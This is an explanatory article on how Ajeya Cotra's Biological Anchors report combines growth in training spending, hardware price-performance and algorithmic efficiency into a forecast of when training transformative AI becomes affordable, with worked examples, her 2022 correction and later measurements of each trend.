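# Effective compute growth assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report

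## How the report combines three growth rates into a forecast

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors) is a draft report on when AI might transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2020 as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from advanced AI. The report estimates the year in which a developer could first afford the computation to train a sufficiently capable model. Most of its 200-odd pages estimate how much computation that would take, by analogy with brains, genomes and evolution. A shorter part projects how much computation developers will be able to buy and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount they need. That projection depends on three growth rates: those of spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency.

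Cotra wrote the report to help Open Philanthropy decide how much money to put into AI risk. She told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the decision depended mostly on whether transformative AI had a decent chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. In a 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization, had put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, so the year 2036 got particular attention. Cotra circulated the draft in September 2020 and warned in the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were still in flux and that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

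Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra took this to mean a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. To estimate how much computation TAI would require, she narrowed the question to training a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. Training, in which a model learns from examples, takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Totals this large are written in scientific notation, where 1e31 FLOP is a 1 followed by 31 zeros. Each extra zero is one order of magnitude.

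### Supply against requirement

For any year Y the model compares two amounts of computation. The supply is simple multiplication:

available FLOP in year Y = dollars spent on one training run × FLOP per dollar

The dollars are the most any developer would pay that year for the computation of a single final training run, which Cotra calls willingness to spend. They don't include salaries or the smaller experiments before the final run. FLOP per dollar is the price-performance of hardware. Multiplying the two gives physical compute, the arithmetic the chips actually perform.

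The requirement starts from the FLOP that a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020, and shrinks as algorithms improve:

required FLOP in year Y = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020

If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every three years, the gain is 2 after three years, 4 after six and 32 after fifteen. Training is affordable once the available FLOP equal or exceed the required FLOP. Multiplying both sides of that comparison by the algorithmic gain changes nothing about when it holds, and gives

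dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ requirement with 2020 algorithms

The left-hand side is effective compute. Performing 1e29 FLOP with algorithms 32 times as efficient as those of 2020 is equivalent to performing 3.2e30 FLOP with the 2020 algorithms. Cotra's spreadsheet instead lowers the compute requirement as algorithms improve, which produces the same dates. Using effective compute puts all three trends on one side of the equation, where their growth rates multiply. Open Philanthropy later published a successor model by Tom Davidson that uses effective compute directly, which he defines as compute combined with the quality of AI algorithms.

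Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra gave it as a probability distribution. It mixes six hypotheses, the "anchors", each with its own distribution and weight. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the medians run from about 1e28 FLOP, for an anchor that looks at the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to about 1e41 FLOP, for one that counts the computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history. The whole mixture spans some 22 orders of magnitude. The probability for year Y is the share of this distribution that lies within reach:

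probability for year Y = sum over anchors of (weight × chance that the anchor's requirement ≤ effective compute in year Y)

The weights on the anchors initially add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, and Cotra reduced it to 3% by 2100. Effective compute also differs somewhat between anchors because she gave each one its own rate of algorithmic progress. She assumed less room for improvement for anchors that already required little compute.

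Cotra's forecast uses a probability distribution for the compute requirement, but only one number per year each for spending, price and algorithmic gain. She produced the distribution with a Monte Carlo simulation in Python, which builds it up from repeated random draws, and copied the result into the spreadsheet that contains the growth inputs. All the spread in the forecast therefore comes from uncertainty about the requirement. Slower growth moves the curve later and stretches it over more years, and faster growth does the opposite. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that leaving out uncertainty about the growth rates makes the model overconfident, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, takes up his objection. It is a fair one, since Cotra herself considered the growth inputs rough. Making them uncertain too would have put more probability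 on both early and late dates.

### The best-guess inputs

The table gives the values Cotra chose for 2025 onward, in 2020 dollars. The right-hand column converts each growth rate into a yearly multiple. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year.

| Input | Best guess | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | |
| Price of computation | halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 |
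| Ceiling on price-performance | 1e24 FLOP per dollar | |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | |
| Spending on the largest run after 2025 | doubles about every 2 years | 1.41 |
| Ceiling on spending | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy | |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year | 1.03 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.41 to 1.22 |

Sources disagree about one row, the doubling time of spending between 2025 and 2040. The report's text gives "about two years". *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's numbers with those of tournament forecasters, lists 2.5 years, which Cotra also used when she read figures off her spreadsheet for Filan. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025 and a willingness to pay about $100 billion in 2040, which implies a doubling every 2.3 years. Spending would reach $181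 billion by 2040 with a two-year doubling time and $64 billion with a 2.5-year one. That difference, a factor of 2.8, is small next to the uncertainty about the compute requirement.

Cotra modeled price-performance and algorithmic efficiency as logistic curves on a logarithmic scale, so each grows at a nearly constant percentage rate at first, then slows and levels off at a maximum. Spending growth slows as spending nears 1% of GDP, and from then on spending grows only as fast as the economy.

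Even without any slowing, going from 4e17 to the ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar would take about 21 doublings, or 53 years. Spending reaches its ceiling sooner, around 2050 in the version of the spreadsheet that Cotra had open in the interview. After that, spending grows 3% a year instead of 41%, and the growth of physical compute drops from about 1.9x to about 1.4x a year. Cotra said that the answers depend more on the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress than on their maximums, because those curves flatten only after about 2060, later than the model's median date.

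### Growth per year

From 2025 to 2040, before the ceilings matter much, the three yearly multiples can be multiplied together. Rising spending (1.41x) and falling compute prices (1.32x) multiply physical compute by about 1.9 a year. Algorithmic progress adds a factor of 1.22 to 1.41, depending on the anchor, so effective compute grows by about 2.3x to 2.6x a year, or tenfold every 2.4 to 2.8 years. If a transformative model needs ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, it therefore becomes affordable about two and a half years later, and the delay is longer once spending has hit its ceiling.

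From 2020 to 2025, however, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every six months, a factor of four each year, until it reached $1 billion. If the price of computation falls as fast in this period as in later years, physical compute grows by about 5.3x a year (4 × 1.32) and effective compute by about 6.4x to 7.5x.

These rates are consistent with her starting point. The largest published training run she knew of was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. It took about 1.3e23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, so a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. Ten doublings of spending turn $1 million into a little over $1 billion, and two doublings of price-performance turn 1e17 FLOP per dollar into 4e17.

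The forecast has physical compute growing fastest in the first five years. It rises about 4,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, then roughly another 12,000-fold over the next fifteen years. With a three-year algorithmic halving time, spending accounts for almost three quarters of the growth in effective compute before 2025, measured in orders of magnitude. After 2025, spending accounts for about two fifths, falling compute prices for a third, and algorithmic progress for the rest.

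Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6x a year as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. This joint figure for two different models falls between the fast rate before 2025 and the slower one after it. The two separate rates better represent Cotra's inputs alone.

### A worked example

Suppose that a transformative model would need 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms halve this requirement every three years. These figures are close to the median case for one of the report's anchors, the "short-horizon neural network". That anchor assumes a model that uses somewhat more computation than a human brain and can learn from feedback that comes within seconds or minutes.

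In 2025 the largest run costs $1 billion, which buys 4e26 FLOP. Five years of algorithmic progress have cut the requirement by a factor of 3.2, to 3.2e30 FLOP, but that is still nearly 8,000 times what the money buys. By 2030 a developer would pay $5.7 billion at 1.6e18 FLOP per dollar and get 9e27 FLOP, while the requirement would be 1e30 FLOP, or 110 times as much.

By 2035, spending has reached $32 billion and a dollar buys 6.4e18 FLOP, for a total of 2e29 FLOP. The requirement, after five halvings, is 3.1e29. A year later, the supply is 3.8e29 and the requirement is 2.5e29, so the model becomes affordable between 2035 and 2036. Effective compute crosses the fixed target of 1e31 FLOP in the same interval, rising from 6.6e30 in 2035 to 1.5e31 in 2036.

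If spending doubles every 2.5 years, the crossing comes slightly later, in mid-2036. The calculation also ignores the ceiling on algorithmic progress, which for this anchor is a hundredfold gain. The gain reaches 36-fold by the crossing, so growth on Cotra's logistic curve would already be slowing. Even if the curve gave only half that gain, the crossing would be delayed by about ten months.

The model gives each year a probability instead of predicting one exact year, because it doesn't assume an exact compute requirement. When effective compute reaches an anchor's median, half of that anchor's weight counts toward the total probability. Effective compute reaches the median of the short-horizon anchor around 2036, and that anchor has a weight of 20%, so it contributes about 10 percentage points. Most of the 5% weight on the anchor with the lowest compute requirement also counts by then,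 along with the lower tails of the anchors with higher requirements. In her interview with Filan, Cotra read a total of about 20% for 2036 from the spreadsheet.

### What the model gave in 2020

With the best-guess inputs, the probability that the computation is affordable reaches 10% by about 2031, 50% by about 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the same figures, and Epoch AI adds intermediate values of about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. Hadshar instead gives 46% for 2050, and Cotra gave the median as 2053 in the interview. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, rounds the results to more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

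All of these are probabilities that some developer could and would pay for the training run. Cotra separately addressed whether transformative AI would exist by then. It could come later than the model implies if developers lack suitable data and training environments, or if regulation or unforeseen technical problems slow progress. It could also come earlier, for example if several cheaper, specialized systems together had a transformative effect before anyone could train a single model to do it.

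Cotra thought the first set of reasons weighed more for dates in the near future, when researchers have had little time to find cheaper routes, and the second set more for dates far off. She therefore thought the model's early probabilities were somewhat too high and its late ones too low. She judged that the two sets of reasons roughly canceled out around the middle of the century, and she gave 2050 as her own median for transformative AI, a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision. Her personal distribution was also somewhat wider than the model's, to allow for the chance that the model was wrong.

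## Spending on training runs and the price of computation

Cotra based her forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 on recent trends, her forecast of $100 billion in 2040 on the finances of large technology companies, and her spending ceiling of 1% of GDP on the cost of past government megaprojects.

### From $1 million to 1% of GDP

Cotra started from AlphaStar's cost of roughly $1 million. She guessed that companies had already completed unpublished runs costing $2 million to $8 million each, perhaps for the language models behind Google Assistant or Google Translate. She thought that doubling this spending every six months was consistent with the recent pace and with what a company like Google could afford. An influential 2018 OpenAI blog post had found that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling even faster, about every three and a half months. According to Hadshar,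 later analysis with more data put the doubling time closer to six months.

Cotra didn't expect these early runs to pay for themselves. She thought excitement about deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced promising research but little revenue. That argument alone doesn't justify a forecast of $1 billion, and her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million. But she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. At that pace, spending would have passed $1 billion during 2023, so her $1 billion forecast for 2025 left some room for delay.

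To estimate spending in 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies had market values close to $1 trillion, about ten times their cash, and she supposed they could borrow 10% to 50% of that value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. They would probably also grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project.

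Only part of that money would pay for the final run. In 2020 a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. Cotra expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, because developers have more reason to economize on everything else when the final run is expensive. At a ratio of 5, a $500 billion project would spend $100 billion on its final run.

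The $100 billion for 2040 implies that spending doubles every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. This doubling time is sensitive to the project's total budget and the ratio of that budget to the cost of the final run. A $200 billion project with a ratio of 10 would leave $20 billion for the final run, and spending would double every 3.5 years. A $500 billion project with a ratio of 2 would leave $250 billion, and spending would double every 1.9 years.

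The ceiling is based on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Shah summarizes these precedents as a government program costing 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. Cotra raised this to 1% a year for five years, reasoning that transformative AI would have more economic and strategic value. The total is 5% of one year's GDP, so a project that costs five times as much as its final training run can spend 1% of GDP on that run. The ceiling would be 2.5% if the project cost twice as much as the final run, and 0.5% if it cost ten times as much.

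In 2021, 1% of US GDP was $233 billion. A single country's output is a natural limit for a government project but less so for a multinational company. The world economy is about four times as large as the US economy, so a ceiling of 1% of world GDP would allow two more doublings of spending.

### Why the price halves every 2.5 years

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would fall at a rate between two historical trends. FLOP per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2008 to 2018, doubling took three to four years. She considered the recent decade more informative than older data and suspected that chip manufacturing was running into diminishing returns. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology,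 so she didn't want to extrapolate the slower rate over the next five decades. A technical adviser also told her that the improvement from Nvidia's V100 chip to the A100, which was new in 2020, suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

She also listed where the gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on hardware trends, breaks her list into factors that multiply to about 144 over roughly 20 years:

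- More efficient transistors make computation 3 times as cheap.
- Chips designed for deep learning contribute a factor of 6. Moving data around accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. Placing memory closer to the arithmetic units could cut total costs by a factor of 3, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could halve them again.
- If chips improve more slowly, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more units (a factor of 2), and buyers can spread the purchase price over more years of use (another 2).
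- Larger production volumes and further specialization contribute a final factor of 2.

A 144-fold gain in 20 years means a doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years would give a 256-fold gain, so the list supports most, but not quite all, of her forecast. The sixfold gain from specialized design can also happen only once, and she expected it within five to ten years. For the pace to continue longer, she relied on unknown improvements and new kinds of hardware, especially optical computing. Her ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar is about six orders of magnitude above the level she expected for 2025. Price-performance had risen by about twice as many orders of magnitude over the previous 60 years.

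The February 2022 post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* disputes this forecast. It predicts that the price will keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits. It attributes the slowdown partly to the end of Dennard scaling, the tendency of smaller transistors to use proportionally less power, which had let each generation of processors run faster. The post gives only a 20% chance that the trend will speed up over the next 20 years and keep that pace for another 30, and so an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic. If the price halves every 3.5 years, a dollar will buy 52 times as much computation after 20 years, a fifth of what Cotra projected.

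One reader replied that the general price of computation matters less than the price for large AI runs, which benefit from specialized chips, better networking and lower precision. Later data supported this reply. In Epoch AI's 2022 study *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs and found that FLOP per second per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years, the same rate Cotra used. It doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs. These results support her rate for the recent past, but they can't confirm it for the 2040s.

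Another reader, who works in the chip industry, raised a longer-term problem. Under Rock's law, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. A factory that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If the world economy doubles only every 25 years, one factory would cost the whole world's annual output by about 2080, and investment would have to slow long before then. Newer factories also produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, but a company that can't afford a whole factory can't build just part of one. Even without slowing, Cotra's price curve would take until about 2080 to reach its ceiling, so she was assuming decades of progress while this constraint tightens.

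Cotra called the price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her quantitative estimates. Chip companies employ people who forecast these costs in detail, but she had not read their reports or interviewed any hardware experts. She considered her forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less certain after that.

### The tenfold correction of 2022

The first mistake Cotra found was in the starting point. Her estimate of 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 assumed renting a V100 for about $1 an hour and using a third of its theoretical speed, which works out to about 28 trillion useful operations per second. In an August 2022 update, which Hadshar quotes, she corrected all three assumptions:

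| Assumption in 2020 | Correction in 2022 | Factor used |
|---|---|---|
| The V100 as the reference chip | The A100 delivered 2 to 3 times as much per dollar | 2.5 |
| The public rental price | Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less | 2.5 |
| One third of theoretical speed in use | Developers now achieved about half | 1.5 |

The factors multiply to 9.4, so a dollar bought nearly 1e18 FLOP in 2020. Cotra left the growth rate unchanged, so the forecast for 2025 rose by the same factor, from 4e17 to about 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. The correction is equivalent to about eight years of falling prices at her rate.

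Part of the change corrects for the V100's age. It was already an old chip in 2020, and Cotra said that its price-performance better described 2018 or 2019. At her assumed rate, price-performance would have improved by a factor of 1.7 in two years, so the A100 was only modestly better than her trend implied. The discount for large buyers is a separate correction, since the report was always about the largest buyers and the public rental price was never the right one for them.

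In the same update, she thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little less likely than before, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. She didn't replace the $1 billion with a new number.

### What a final run costs

A test of the spending forecast has to use the cost of one final training run, which can be a small fraction of a company's capital spending or its total spending on research compute. Capital spending pays for chips and data centers that the company will use for years, partly to serve customers. Research compute includes experiments and abandoned runs.

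Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of the final training run alone grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1x, for systems from 2009 to July 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.3x to 3.6x. Cotra's doubling every six months is 4x a year, which is above that interval. Starting from $1 million in 2020, growth of 3.1x a year gives about $280 million in 2025, close to her conservative forecast. Starting from the $2 million to $8 million that she guessed for unpublished runs, it gives $560 million to $2.3 billion. Much of the uncertainty about 2025 therefore comes from uncertainty about what the largest runs cost in 2020, which nobody outside the companies knew.

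An estimate from 2023 fits Cotra's forecast better. Hadshar reports that Epoch AI put the most expensive training run so far at less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra forecast for 2025, but above the $35 million that tournament forecasters expected for 2024. If spending doubled every six months to reach $1 billion in 2025, it would be $63 million in 2023, which is within that range. Hadshar rightly described the 2025 forecast as much higher than the 2023 estimate, but Cotra's growth path implied a gap of that size two years earlier.

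### Whether the errors offset each other

Physical compute is easier to compare than dollars, because researchers often estimate a run's cost from its FLOP and the price of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that physical compute grew 3.6x a year, a rate it takes from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Davidson's successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. The rate is based on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans for the next few years. By coincidence, the article gives the same number for the growth in *effective* compute that Cotra and Davidson expected.

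GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of mid-2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. At a growth rate of 3.6x a year, training compute would reach about 1e26 FLOP at the start of 2025 and 3.4e26 at the end. Cotra's original inputs gave 4e26 for 2025, four times the first value and slightly more than the second. The trend can't predict the size of any one run, and the largest may well be above it, but her projection of physical compute for 2025 was about right.

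The original forecast for 2025 was accurate partly because of errors in opposite directions. Cotra multiplied $1 billion by 4e17 FLOP per dollar. With the corrected figure of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, the same budget buys 3.8e27 FLOP, more than ten times the trend value even at the end of 2025. Her 2022 update corrected the price-performance estimate, which was too low, but kept the spending forecast, which was probably too high, so in this respect the corrected model fits 2025 less well than the original.

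The size of each error depends on how price is defined. Hadshar's comparison implies that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar had passed even 3.8e18 by 2023. But a run on the 3.6x trend would have used about 1.4e25 FLOP in the middle of that year, and if it cost between $35 million and $100 million, a dollar bought at most 4e17 FLOP. Differences in timing probably can't explain so wide a gap. Estimates from a chip's specifications often assume its peak speed, and real runs lose much of that speed while chips wait for data from one another. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, found that the connections between its chips were the bottleneck when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B. On this evidence, if computation for a whole run was cheaper than Cotra's original estimate implied, it was cheaper by much less than a factor of ten.

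Cotra expected physical compute to grow only 1.9x a year after 2025. That is a 23-fold increase from 2025 to 2030, whereas 3.6x a year would give a 600-fold increase. The slowdown comes entirely from her assumption that spending would grow more slowly.

The physical limits are further off. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a project in which the US government pools private computing resources and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. It calculates that such a project could complete a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, even with limits on electricity. Cotra's original path reaches 2.6e27 by then, about one eightieth as much. The calculation assumes ample political support and isn't a prediction that anyone will start such a project. Cotra's ceiling on spending is based on the same precedents, but developers in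 her model don't reach it until about 2050.

### Run length

Astral Codex Ten lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored. A run's total FLOP is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the run's length in seconds. A developer can therefore increase a run's compute without buying more chips by training for longer.

Whether a model needs a separate term for the length of a training run depends on what counts as spending. Suppose a company buys chips for $4 billion and uses them for four years, which works out to about $1 billion a year. A three-month run on all of them costs $250 million, and a six-month run costs $500 million and performs twice as many FLOP. Cotra counted the cost of the run, so her formula includes the extra three months as extra dollars. The article instead defines willingness to spend as money for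 chips and data centers. By that measure the company spends $4 billion in both cases, so the model needs a separate term for run length to account for the extra FLOP.

So Cotra's formula doesn't need a separate term for run length, and adding one would count it twice. But run length does affect how one should project her spending input. The cost of a final run can rise faster than investment in chips while runs keep getting longer, but that can't continue indefinitely. Participants in the forecasting tournament noted a general view that runs of more than a few months are unwise, and going from three months to six adds only one doubling.

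### The Moore's law objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report's entire model amounts to one assumption, that Moore's law continues. If the price of computation falls for long enough, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even the amount needed to re-run evolution.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one also assumes no meteor hits the Earth before the computation becomes affordable. He argued that the model is still useful because, given such assumptions, it calculates when the computation will become affordable. He added that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the question hardly mattered.

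The comparison with a meteor is too generous to the model, because a forecaster can set aside an unlikely event like a meteor strike, but the rate at which prices fall helps determine the model's answer. Between 2025 and the model's median year of 2052, FLOP per dollar grows about 1,800-fold, while spending grows about 540-fold and reaches its ceiling. Falling prices thus supply slightly more than half of the growth in physical compute over that period, measured in orders of magnitude, and nearly all the growth after it.

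The objection is therefore strongest for the later part of the forecast and weaker for the years before 2040, when rising spending contributes more to the growth in compute than falling prices do. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* applies it to the later period, against Karnofsky's remark that this century will probably bring enough computation for even very conservative estimates of the requirement. The post attributes that prediction mainly to the assumed fall in prices, and notes that under Cotra's own conservative inputs developers don't come close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100.

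## The rate of algorithmic progress

Cotra studied algorithmic efficiency less than any other main component of the model. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote in the report. She took a halving time of about 16 months from research on image recognition and lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years. Most later measurements of the halving time are below one year.

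### From 16 months to 2 years or more

Cotra's main source was an OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It measured how much less computation newer models needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, and its top five guesses included the right category 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs to the same accuracy and added up the FLOP used. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, two versions of ShuffleNet were 21 and 25 times as efficient, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, was 44 times as efficient. Six models, including AlexNet, set efficiency records for their time, and the trend across them shows the computation needed halving every 16 months.

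The factor of 44 depends somewhat on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to a factor of 30. That would lengthen the halving time by less than two months.

Cotra also considered Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers problems such as chess, factoring and physics simulations. She didn't examine it in detail, because it mostly predates the deep learning boom and its results are hard to convert into halving times. Instead she relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped with the report and thought Grace's results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

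Cotra then lengthened these figures because both sources deal with narrow problems that have clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers can optimize for them directly. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because none exists yet. The compute needed to train one can fall only as a by-product of work on other systems, such as image classifiers and language models. A transformative model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

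Cotra gave no formula for the adjustment. Her halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the 16-month halving time for AlexNet. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and expected some readers to prefer shorter times. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected faster progress than she did, at least in image classification. Hadshar derives a halving time of 1.6 years from their ImageNet forecasts, but they were more conservative than Cotra about spending and prices.

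Hernandez and Brown also reported evidence for a shorter halving time. In machine translation, the computation needed to match a given system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. They credited most of the AlexNet gains to techniques that aren't specific to images, but warned that these might help much less with some kinds of reasoning.

They also thought that their method underestimates progress, because it measures gains only after a capability exists. Scaling up an older game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might have taken 1,000 or more times as much computation as AlphaGo used. A comparison that begins with AlphaGo misses that reduction. This kind of gain is the relevant one for Cotra's model, which concerns a capability that nobody has reached.

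### Halving times and ceilings by anchor

Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time and limit on the total gain after 2020. The last column shows how long reaching that limit would take if progress never slowed.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Maximum gain | Time to reach the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOM (100x) | 23 years |
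| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 FLOP | 3 years | 2 OOM (100x) | 20 years |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 3 years | 3 OOM (1,000x) | 30 years |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 FLOP | 2 years | 3 OOM (1,000x) | 20 years |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 FLOP | 2 years | 4 OOM (10,000x) | 27 years |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 2 years | 5 OOM (100,000x) | 33 years |

OOM stands for orders of magnitude. Cotra's curves are logistic, so progress slows as it approaches the maximum, and the last part of each gain arrives later than the table shows.

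Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress, and less room for it, for anchors with low compute requirements. She reasoned that if a transformative model needs little computation, the algorithms of 2020 must already be fairly good, and further savings will be hard to find. Under the lifetime anchor, machine learning should already be roughly as efficient as human learning, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. The evolution anchor instead starts from an extremely wasteful search, so researchers have far more to improve.

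Cotra also allowed for breakthroughs that make an impossible training task feasible. A halving time can't represent these. They fit most naturally in the model's probability that every anchor is too low, a probability that falls over the century.

### Later measurements

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate on ImageNet without retraining any models. They fitted a formula to 124 image classifiers, with accuracy depending on training compute, the amount of training data, and the year. Improvement over time that compute and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes both the earlier estimate of 16 months and Cotra's 2 years.

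Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month estimate may also include gains from using chips more fully. Cotra already counts those gains under FLOP per dollar, so putting the estimate into her spreadsheet could count some of them twice. Where Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't count a model's operations, they estimated them from training time and the chips' peak speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. Software that brought chips closer to their peak speed would shorten training, and so would look like a better algorithm.

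For language models, the evidence against her range is stronger. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, analyzed how well hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. It estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Even Cotra's fastest rate is well outside that interval, though the estimates varied widely across versions of the statistical model. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes gains from later training.

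Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead ran experiments on individual innovations. They found that newer algorithms save proportionally more computation in larger models, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* explains. Most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. With model size and the amount of data held constant, efficiency improved only about 1.6x a year, which halves the computation needed every 18 months.

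Cotra's formula multiplies physical compute by an algorithmic gain that is the same at every scale. If the gain instead grows with scale, some of the measured algorithmic progress depends on rising budgets. Slower spending growth after 2025, which Cotra assumed, would then slow algorithmic progress too.

Epoch AI has since measured algorithmic progress on more than text prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), its study with Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Ho's later review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts progress in pre-training at several-fold a year.

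Astral Codex Ten uses an Epoch AI figure of 3.0x a year for algorithmic progress, compared with about 1.3x for Cotra. At 3x a year, algorithms would have become 243 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, more than the hundredfold maximum Cotra allowed over the whole century for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. If Epoch's figure applies to a transformative model, those ceilings were too low as well.

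### Old capabilities and the frontier

The compute needed to match an old model can fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute. It finds that the necessary compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months. Unlike Ho's estimate, this includes gains from post-training.

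A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post thought this was an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. The same commenter thought 3x a year was too low for catch-up, because it leaves out post-training and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation requires an existing model, so it can make a transformative model cheaper to reproduce but can't help anyone train the first one. The catch-up rate is therefore too high for Cotra's purpose.

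In chess, whether hardware or software contributed more depends on the level of play chosen as the target. In a discussion that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Christiano compared a modern chess engine with the program that won the 1995 computer championship. Modern algorithms could have won that tournament with about one fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of computation more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level. But software matters far more if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms can't reach it with any practical amount of computation.

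*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, examines a different quantity, how fast the price of using a trained model falls for a given benchmark score. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining gain in algorithmic efficiency was about 3x a year.

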